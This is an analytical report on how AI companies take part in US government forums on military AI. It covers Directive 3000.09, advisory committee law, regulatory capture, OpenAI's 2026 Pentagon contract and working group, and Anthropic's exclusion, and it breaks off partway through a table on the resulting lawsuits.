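# AI companies in government working groups on national security, and their influence on military AI rules

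## How military AI rules are made and how a company can influence them

Governments that buy advanced AI for military and intelligence work often ask the companies that sell it for advice on how to use it. In the United States, company executives and researchers have given that advice on standing advisory boards, on a commission that Congress created, and in smaller groups that meet in private. In this report, "forum" means any board, commission, working group or series of meetings that a government convenes and companies attend. Most of the companies are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out the computing power the models run on.

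Many of these companies sell to the agencies they advise. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. (The department, commonly known as the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) A company in that position has knowledge that officials need and a financial interest in what they decide.

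### The layers of rules

A company's advice can matter more for some rules than for others. US rules on military AI come in five layers, and different people control each layer.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | A company's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, mainly the yearly defence authorization act | Congress, normally with the President's signature | About a year per cycle | Lobbying, testimony |
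| Presidential memorandum | The President | As fast as staff can draft it | Advice to White House staff |
| Pentagon directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | Months to years | Advisory boards, working groups, private meetings |
| Contract clause | The agency and the company together | Days to months | Negotiation |
| Usage policy | The company alone | At will | Its own decision |

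Congress attaches policy to the defence authorization act it passes every year. On autonomous weapons, it has so far used the act mainly to keep itself informed. The fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and explain why. The fiscal 2025 act added an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed, and the fiscal 2026 act requires notice whenever the Pentagon waives the directive's reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists all three requirements. None of them limits what the Pentagon may build, and as of April 2026 Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability.

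The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to go further in June 2026. Its draft of the fiscal 2027 act would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human supervision involves, including a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. The committee finished its draft on 10 June, so wording can enter a bill within days, even though the bill needs months to pass both chambers.

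A President can replace a predecessor's policy by signing a new one. President Trump did this on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies and rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. Such a memorandum binds officials but creates no right that an outsider could enforce in court. Parts of it can be secret, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. A memorandum can also lead to changes in lower-level rules. Trump gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned that order a week later in a letter about the risks of a rapid rewrite.

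Directives are the Pentagon's standing internal instructions. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023. The procedure did not require a ten-year gap, as the 90-day deadline of 2026 shows.

A contract clause needs only the agreement of the two parties, and it can settle matters that the upper layers don't address. The most disputed example is the "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one that the company's usage policy prohibits. A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may and may not do with its product. Anthropic's, for instance, prohibits using its models to develop or design weapons. A company can change its usage policy at any time without anyone else's approval, but the policy restricts a government customer only as far as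 the contract incorporates it or the company builds its limits into the product.

So companies have the most control over the rules with the least legal force. An agency can refuse to sign a contract that contains a vendor's restrictions, and a President can tell every agency to refuse. If a company wants its view to last beyond the next negotiation, it has to get that view into a directive, a memorandum or a statute, which requires access to the people who write them.

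### Why the public seldom gets to comment

When a civilian agency wants to limit a pollutant, for example, it must normally publish a draft rule in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal), invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it issues the final rule. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. It lets readers compare the draft with the final rule and look up which company asked for which change.

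Most military AI policy leaves no such record because it is exempt from notice-and-comment rulemaking. Section 553(a) of title 5 of the U.S. Code exempts anything that involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", as well as matters of agency management, personnel and contracts. A Pentagon directive on weapons fits the military exemption and arguably the management one too. The *Reg Map*, the government's own guide to rulemaking, lists further exemptions for general statements of policy and for rules of agency organization, procedure or practice. The procedure applies to agencies, so it does not cover Congress or the President. General procurement regulations are a partial exception because a separate statute requires public comment on many of them, but the terms of a single contract with a frontier lab go through no public process.

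In a statement published in February 1974, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress abolish the blanket exemption for military and foreign affairs. It proposed instead to exempt matters that an executive order requires officials to keep secret, and to let agencies exempt narrow classes of rules if they gave reasons. The Conference had made a similar recommendation about contracts in 1969. Congress has kept both exemptions. The Conference also pointed out that agencies need no new law to invite comments on exempt rules, and urged them to do so where appropriate. The Pentagon may therefore publish a draft directive on autonomous weapons for public comment, but it does not have to.

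Without a public docket, officials choose whom to consult. They can easily consult a company that has a contract and security-cleared staff, while a human rights group or a small competitor may not learn that a draft exists.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, realistic testing of hardware and software, and a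 legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vessels or drones against incoming attack. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons and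 situations. A commander may exercise enough judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, without anyone approving each shot.

That flexibility lets advisers change the rule's effect without changing its text, for example by persuading officials that a certain kind of supervision is "appropriate" for a drone swarm.

The directive covers only weapons, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. It therefore doesn't apply to a language model that sorts intercepted messages or helps to plan a raid. As of April 2026, frontier labs were publicly known to be doing this kind of work for the Pentagon, but there was no public sign of a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. For most of what the labs sell, then, contract clauses and usage policies set limits that the directive does not.

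Companies have no seat in the directive's review process. An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group helps the senior officials with their reviews, and every member must be a federal employee or a service member on active duty. A company that wants to influence the rules needs another forum, and a different law may apply to groups that include outsiders.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after advisory groups had multiplied and their operations had become hard to follow. The Senate committee behind the bill warned that advisers working out of public view could influence officials in ways that did not serve the public. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024) counts 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal 2023.

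The Act generally covers any group that the President or an agency sets up or controls to get advice, provided that at least one member is not a federal employee. A "task force" or "working group" can count, whatever it is called. Before a covered group may meet, the agency must file a charter stating the group's purpose. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and a federal officer must attend every meeting. The agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead, open it to the public unless a legal exemption applies, and keep minutes that record who came and what they discussed. The notice period was 15 days until the government rewrote the implementing rule in December 2025. The current text is *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). The committee can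 only advise, and officials may ignore its advice. Compliance is uneven, and congressional auditors found in 2020 that some committees fell short on their minutes.

The type of appointment an agency gives a board member matters a good deal when that member works for a vendor. An agency can appoint an outsider as a "special government employee", who must exercise independent judgment, disclose financial interests and resolve conflicts. Alternatively, it can appoint the same person as a "representative", who presents the views of a company, an industry or some other group. Agencies do not review representatives for conflicts of interest, because representatives are supposed to be partial. An executive of a cloud provider could sit on a board in either capacity, and the public would learn different things about that person's finances in each case.

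An agency can lawfully get company advice without these duties in several ways. It can ask for individual opinions instead of a collective one. If an official invites ten executives to a roundtable, hears each in turn and seeks no joint recommendation, the Act does not apply. The 2025 rule also lists listening sessions and fact-finding meetings as examples, and it separately exempts groups that meet to exchange facts or information. The boundary is less clear when the same people meet repeatedly. For small groups of experts, the rule's example covers only those that "do not involve regular meetings and collective recommendations". A standing working group that produced a common text would struggle to meet that condition.

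A company can also exert influence through a subcommittee. A subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee is generally exempt from the Act's requirements, even if its members come from outside the parent committee. A few people can draft a text in private and hand it to the full committee, which debates it in public. Under the regulations in the eCFR, however, the subcommittee's own meetings must follow the open-meeting rules if the parent committee adopts its advice without further deliberation.

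Committees that deal with secrets can also close their meetings to the public. The agency head must give written reasons under the Government in the Sunshine Act, an open-meetings law whose exemptions include classified matters and trade secrets. The committee must still keep minutes of closed sessions and issue a summary of its activities at least once a year, but what was said about a particular draft may stay secret for decades.

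The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts advisory committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve. It also exempts those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director finds that national security rules out compliance. The Pentagon has no such exemption, though Congress can exempt a particular committee by statute. If a committee's founding document doesn't specify whether the Act applies, the head of the sponsoring agency or a court is likely to decide, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner. In practice, the agency that wants the advice will often decide first, and a court will consider the question only if someone outside learns of the meetings and sues.

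### Influence and capture

People who object to companies in these forums usually cite regulatory capture, in which rules meant to serve the public come to serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that regulation is, in general, "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). He had in mind established firms that welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out.

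Later writers widened the term "regulatory capture". In a 2006 review of the economic literature, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that supervise them, from a broad one, in which special interests affect what the state does in any field. The broad sense is too loose for judging a forum, because any company advice that an official accepted would count as capture, including good advice.

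*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), drawing on Dal Bó and others, defines regulatory capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. If a lab tells the Pentagon that its model misreads thermal images in the rain, and the Pentagon adds a wet-weather test, the lab has influenced the rule, but this is not capture. If the same lab persuades officials to drop a logging requirement because logs are expensive and might embarrass it after an accident, the case for capture is strong. If the Pentagon drops the requirement on its own initiative, to field weapons sooner, the result may be just as bad for the public, but it is not capture.

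Military AI fits the classic theory imperfectly because the theory concerns rules that bind the seller, whereas Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon, which is the customer. A vendor's interest in such a rule is therefore indirect. Loose limits on use enlarge the market, and demanding test standards can favour the few companies able to meet them, which is closer to what Stigler described. A company may also want strict limits for the sake of its reputation or its employees, or because it believes they are right, in which case its advice conflicts with its interest in selling more. The definition still works in all these cases, but applying it requires someone to decide what the public interest is, and people disagree in good faith about that on autonomous weapons.

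Information capture is the form most likely to arise in a forum of technical experts. It is the influence a company gains because officials depend on it for the facts they need to make a rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the phrase more narrowly in 2010, for companies that submit more material than an agency can process. Wei and colleagues call that tactic "information overload" and group it with "agenda-setting", where companies steer which problems and measurements officials attend to, and "information management", where they share some facts and withhold or distort others. A company can influence a rule in these ways without lying, because officials who have only its test results will tend to write the rule around what it chose to test.

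The danger grows as the government's own expertise shrinks. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Four questions for each case

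To tell influence from capture in a real forum, one has to ask four things about it.

1. Who sat in the room? The answer includes each member's employer and formal status, and also who was missing: competitors, military lawyers, independent researchers, civil liberties groups.

2. What text was on the table? Members who mark up a draft directive can alter a binding rule. Members who exchange views on foreign threats may change how officials think, but their effect is much harder to find on paper.

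3. What changed between draft and outcome? Ideally both versions are public. Where they are not, the policies in force before and after the forum met are a rough substitute, and a poor one if several other pressures were at work in the same months.

4. What would probably have happened without the companies? Minutes cannot settle this. Indirect evidence can help, such as the position officials had taken before the forum met, or the text that a comparable body produced with no company members. If the rule would have come out the same anyway, the companies did not capture it, however well it suits them.

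## The Pentagon working group announced with OpenAI's contract in 2026

On 2 March 2026 OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI companies and defence officials. The announcement was two sentences long and appeared in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's blog post about its new contract to supply models for classified networks. There is almost no other public record of the group, but there is more about the contract, including two versions of a limit on surveillance. The contract shows how a frontier lab can negotiate a rule on military AI directly with the officials who will apply it.

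### From the first deal to the amendment

OpenAI already held one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts of July 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend that work to its classified networks, and its talks with Anthropic broke down because Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contacted Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework within 24 hours.

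On 27 February Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", meaning the technical, policy and human controls that sit between a model and its users. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Altman announced the deal the same day. On 28 February OpenAI published a post with extracts from the contract and three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

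The extracts were less strict than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had been trying to avoid. OpenAI argued that other protections compensated for this. Its models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices, which can include drones. OpenAI would operate the safety stack itself, and its security-cleared engineers would work alongside the military.

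Many people were unconvinced, including some at OpenAI. Employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one research scientist posted that the deal was not worth it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Altman conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and renegotiated it with Michael. By 2 March they had agreed on further wording about surveillance, though nobody had formally signed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. OpenAI published the new terms that day and mentioned the working group directly below them.

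### What is on record about the group

OpenAI said the working group would include leaders of the frontier labs, cloud providers, and people from the Pentagon's "policy and operational communities", and that it would cover "emerging AI capabilities, privacy, and national security challenges". OpenAI also said it would take part and expected the group to be an important forum for "ongoing dialogue".

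In describing the working group, OpenAI did not name a chair, another member company or a date for the first meeting, or mention a charter. Nothing public shows whether the group could make recommendations, whether anyone would keep minutes, or whether officials would have to respond to what they heard. The list of participants includes no academics, civil liberties groups or independent testers. It is unclear whether the "policy and operational communities" include military lawyers and the Pentagon's own weapons testers.

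Four web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no charter, no member list and no sign that the group had met, though they cannot rule out a meeting, especially a classified one. The searches did find two other bodies from later in the year. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August White House officials were working with companies on secret safety measures. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October a presidential task force began work under a charter. Neither appears to be the group that OpenAI described.

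The labs' contracts already allowed them to advise the Pentagon without a working group. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In the July 2025 contracts, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of upcoming models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions, threats and future plans.

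Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts, telling The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and stressed dangers that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. The arrangement risks information capture, since the Pentagon is buying an account of a product's dangers from its seller. A working group would have added the other companies. Competitors might correct one another's claims, or they might find that they all want the same thing and ask for it together.

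### A rule made by negotiation

The contract set some of the rules that a regulation would normally set. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this practice "regulation by contract" and argues that it cannot provide the public deliberation or durability of a statute. The terms bind only the two parties, who can rewrite them whenever both agree.

How far a vendor can restrict government use depends on the purchasing route, the contract type and the negotiated terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose its contract type, but press reports suggest that the Pentagon used "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. If so, as Tillipman points out, OpenAI has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated.

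The surveillance terms are the part of this negotiation that outsiders can follow, because OpenAI published wording from before and after the criticism.

| | February text | March addition |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional use for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" |
| Data | "Private information" | Expressly includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
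| Link to existing law | Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, Executive Order 12333, Pentagon directives | "Applicable laws", including the Fourth Amendment and the same two statutes |
| Intent | Not mentioned | "Intentionally", "deliberate" |
| Intelligence agencies | Not excluded | Excluded without a new agreement, according to OpenAI, but not in the quoted contract terms |

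The March wording closed a gap on purchased data. The February limit covered "private information", which arguably does not include records that anyone can buy. Brokers sell phone locations, browsing histories and financial records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Such records matter more once an AI model can assemble scattered details into a full picture of one person's life, a risk that Fortune (2026) described.

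OpenAI at first defended the February text by pointing to existing law. A spokesperson said the military could use publicly available information only for authorized national security missions, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). A day later, the company published an explicit limit.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the limit. Suppose an analyst at a military command asks the model to trace a named American's movements from purchased phone data. The Pentagon could have argued that the February text allowed this if the analyst had a foreign intelligence purpose. Under the March text, it looks like deliberate tracking, which the Pentagon has agreed is prohibited. Suppose instead that the analyst asks which phones have visited a foreign consulate in Houston, and the results include phones belonging to 300 Americans. Because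 the analyst was looking for foreign agents, the Pentagon could say that it did not "intentionally" put anyone else under surveillance.

Critics concentrated on that second kind of case. Tillipman warned that the word "intentionally" could swallow the prohibition, because compliance would depend on how officials describe a task and not on what the model produces. A former Pentagon AI official, speaking anonymously to The Intercept, called the qualifier a "get out of jail free card". The published terms also leave "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring" undefined. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance" at all. (Carson co-founded a political group that takes some of its money from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.)

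The reference to "applicable laws" may merely reinforce the ban, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids. If it limits the ban, the contract would have the same gaps as the law. Tech Policy Press pointed out that existing law permits some very large surveillance programmes, including warrantless collection of many Americans' communications. The amendment did not change the contract's terms on weapons. Nolan reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but said it did not address autonomous weapons.

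The March text is tighter on purchased data but does much less about information that officials collect incidentally. The change is hard to call regulatory capture, since a vendor asked its customer for a stricter limit and got one. Tillipman attributes it to public backlash, including the employees' letter and a user boycott, rather than to any formal legal review. Critics were able to attack the earlier wording only because extracts had been published.

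OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated other terms in private. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released contract document with a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to that numbered version of the contract. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the clause after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If OpenAI is right, it secured the removal of a term that would have weakened its safeguards. The public cannot check this because the Pentagon has not released a final text that settles the matter.

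### Whether the contract freezes the weapons policy

OpenAI said in the February post that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons policies "as they exist today", so use of its models would still have to meet the current standards if the government changed its laws or policies. This claim became important in practice in June 2026, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09.

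OpenAI's published contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, "consistent with applicable law". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither provision gives a date for the law or policy it refers to. The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous testing before deployment.

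Suppose that a new directive no longer requires realistic testing in urgent cases and lets a commander release a drone swarm that picks its own targets. A military command then wants an OpenAI model, running in a data centre, to assign those targets over a radio link. The published wording supports at least three answers on whether the contract allows this.

- If the contract freezes policy, the 2023 directive still governs this model. The command has to test the system to the old standard or use another company's model, and two sets of rules apply on the same network.
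- If the contract follows policy as it changes, "Department policy" means whatever is in force on the day. The ban applies only where policy requires human control, so once the requirement goes, the ban goes with it.
- If the date fixes only the testing sentence, the command must still test the system, but the rule on human control changes with the new directive. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the parties put a date on the one thing they meant to fix.

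Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, supported the first answer, writing on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue for the second. In their reading, even the dated sentence only describes the directive and creates no duty of its own. They add that contracts that fix the law at signing use an explicit "freezing clause", and OpenAI published none.

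They also rely on Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had given free passes for life to a couple to settle an injury claim. Congress later outlawed free passes, and the Court refused to enforce the deal. That case fits the drone example only loosely, because the new law forbade what the railroad had promised. A looser weapons directive would not forbid anything, so the Pentagon could keep testing OpenAI's model to the 2023 standard, just as it could promise a supplier to drive a truck only on paved roads.

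*United States v. Winstar* (1996) is a closer precedent. Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to healthy savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. Howard and Versweyveld cite the case to show that a duty to comply with "applicable" rules covers later rules as well. But while the new statute stood, the Court held the government liable for breaking its specific promises. A specific promise to keep the 2023 weapons standard for OpenAI's models might therefore support a claim in court, although the usual remedy is money, paid long after the event.

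Much depends on whether the Pentagon made such a promise. The published extracts do not contain one, but it could appear in a definition of "applicable law", a clause on later policy changes, or a clause on which document prevails in a conflict. Howard and Versweyveld accept that OpenAI may have a freezing clause it did not publish, though that would surprise them. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment that The Intercept obtained.

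Even a complete freeze would preserve less than OpenAI's red line suggests, because the 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap. If a new directive defined the term more narrowly, and the contract followed it, the ban would cover fewer systems even if its wording stayed the same.

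OpenAI's flat refusal to direct autonomous weapons therefore depends mainly on its control of the software. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that this control could restrict the Pentagon more than the contractual bans Anthropic wanted. But if the safety stack blocks something lawful, the Pentagon can invoke its right to use the software for "all lawful purposes", and outsiders don't know which term would prevail.

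### Whether the advisory committee law covers the group

A contract amendment changes the terms for one company, while a standing group of labs could have worked out terms for all of them. OpenAI seemed to want common terms, since it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same deal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act might apply to such a group.

OpenAI's description includes two of the facts that bring a group under the Act: the Pentagon would convene the group, and its members would include company leaders who are not federal employees. The description leaves out whether the members would give collective advice or only exchange information. In OpenAI's phrase "ongoing dialogue," the word "ongoing" suggests regular meetings, which make an exemption harder to claim, but "dialogue" suggests that nobody would vote on a recommendation.

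The Pentagon could reasonably treat the meetings as an exchange of information if the labs only met officials four times a year to explain what their new models could do. The Act would very probably apply if the labs' representatives used those meetings to draft a standard surveillance clause and then sent it to the Under Secretary, because they would be giving collective advice. It is harder to say whether the Act would apply if an official circulated a draft of the new weapons directive, heard each executive object to the same paragraph, and deleted that paragraph. The executives would not have made a joint recommendation, but the effect would be much the same.

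The Pentagon could also keep the work outside the Act by making the group a subcommittee of an existing advisory board, or by dropping the group and consulting each lab separately under the 2025 contracts, which already require the labs to give feedback on strategy.

If the Act did apply, the group would need a charter and a balanced membership, and balance would be hard to achieve when its only outside members are vendors. Company leaders would most likely sit as "representatives" of their employers, which would exempt them from conflict-of-interest review.

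The lack of a charter therefore has several possible explanations. The Pentagon may have abandoned the plan, convened the group and decided that the Act did not cover it, or held meetings without a required charter. Based on OpenAI's description alone, the Pentagon could lawfully run the group outside the Act, provided the members never produced common advice.

### Which companies might have had a seat

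In May 2026, two months after OpenAI's announcement, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to allow their AI on its classified networks, and then added Oracle. The current text of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight and describes the purpose as "lawful operational use". The Pentagon has not linked these agreements to the working group, but they are the best available guide to which companies might have been in it. The table compares them with the July 2025 awards announced by the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025).

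| Company | July 2025 award | May 2026 agreement | Category in OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Frontier lab |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Frontier lab and cloud provider |
| xAI | Yes | Through its owner, SpaceX | Frontier lab |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Frontier lab |
| Reflection | No | Yes | AI model developer |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Cloud provider |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Yes | Cloud provider |
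| Oracle | No | Yes, added later | Cloud provider |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Mainly a chip maker |

Nearly every company on the May list fits one of OpenAI's two categories, with Nvidia the main exception. OpenAI's description has no obvious place for software integrators such as Palantir, although Tillipman notes that the military accessed Anthropic's Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven system. An integrator's contracts can determine how a model is used in the field, so a discussion of limits would be incomplete without integrators.

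Anthropic is the only one of the four labs from July 2025 without a May agreement. OpenAI had asked the government to try to resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic, and hoped the March terms would open a way for other labs. If the Pentagon instead drew the group from the May signatories, officials would have discussed privacy and surveillance only with companies that had already agreed to supply AI for any lawful operational use, and not with Anthropic, which had refused a contract over limits in those areas.

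## Anthropic's exclusion and the 2026 rules that overrode company limits

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to accept an "any lawful use" clause. The refusal ended its role as a leading AI supplier to the Pentagon and led to two lawsuits. The dispute is relevant to regulatory capture because the government imposed terms that an important vendor opposed. In June, President Trump applied much of the same thinking to the intelligence agencies through NSPM-11, and members of Congress also proposed rules.

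### From contract to ultimatum

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's highly restricted classified networks, Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute, based on mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's July 2025 contract was to run for two years.

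Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical way to block a prohibited use.

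In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole workforce. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The instruction came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", in a passage on "Responsible AI", the label for the policy that the Pentagon had built on its 2020 ethics principles.

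Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from early December to early March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that they had never raised such concerns, and that they would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

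Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and kept Anthropic out of purchases for national security systems. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei another contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

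### Why neither side gave way

Amodei defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and said that they "may prove critical for our national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service. He gave two reasons for the limit on surveillance. Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, he wrote, and AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. An "any lawful use" clause cannot solve the second problem, because it permits whatever the law does not prohibit.

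The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a four-page memo, Michael listed more practical complaints:

- Anthropic wanted terms stricter than the law.
- It had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that at a meeting in December its leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.
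- It had become hostile in the press while the talks were still going on.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The complaint about phone calls is partly reasonable, since a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company to decide. But the calls were about exceptions that Anthropic was offering to grant, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other part in operational decisions. As for the raid, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

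The two sides barely argued about whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. Officials could therefore check for themselves the company's claim that Claude was not reliable enough, and nothing in Judge Lin's order suggests that they had evidence against it. They objected to a vendor setting the limit at all. This was close to the opposite of information capture, since Anthropic gained nothing by supplying facts about its product's weaknesses.

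### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to review exclusions under the later one, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
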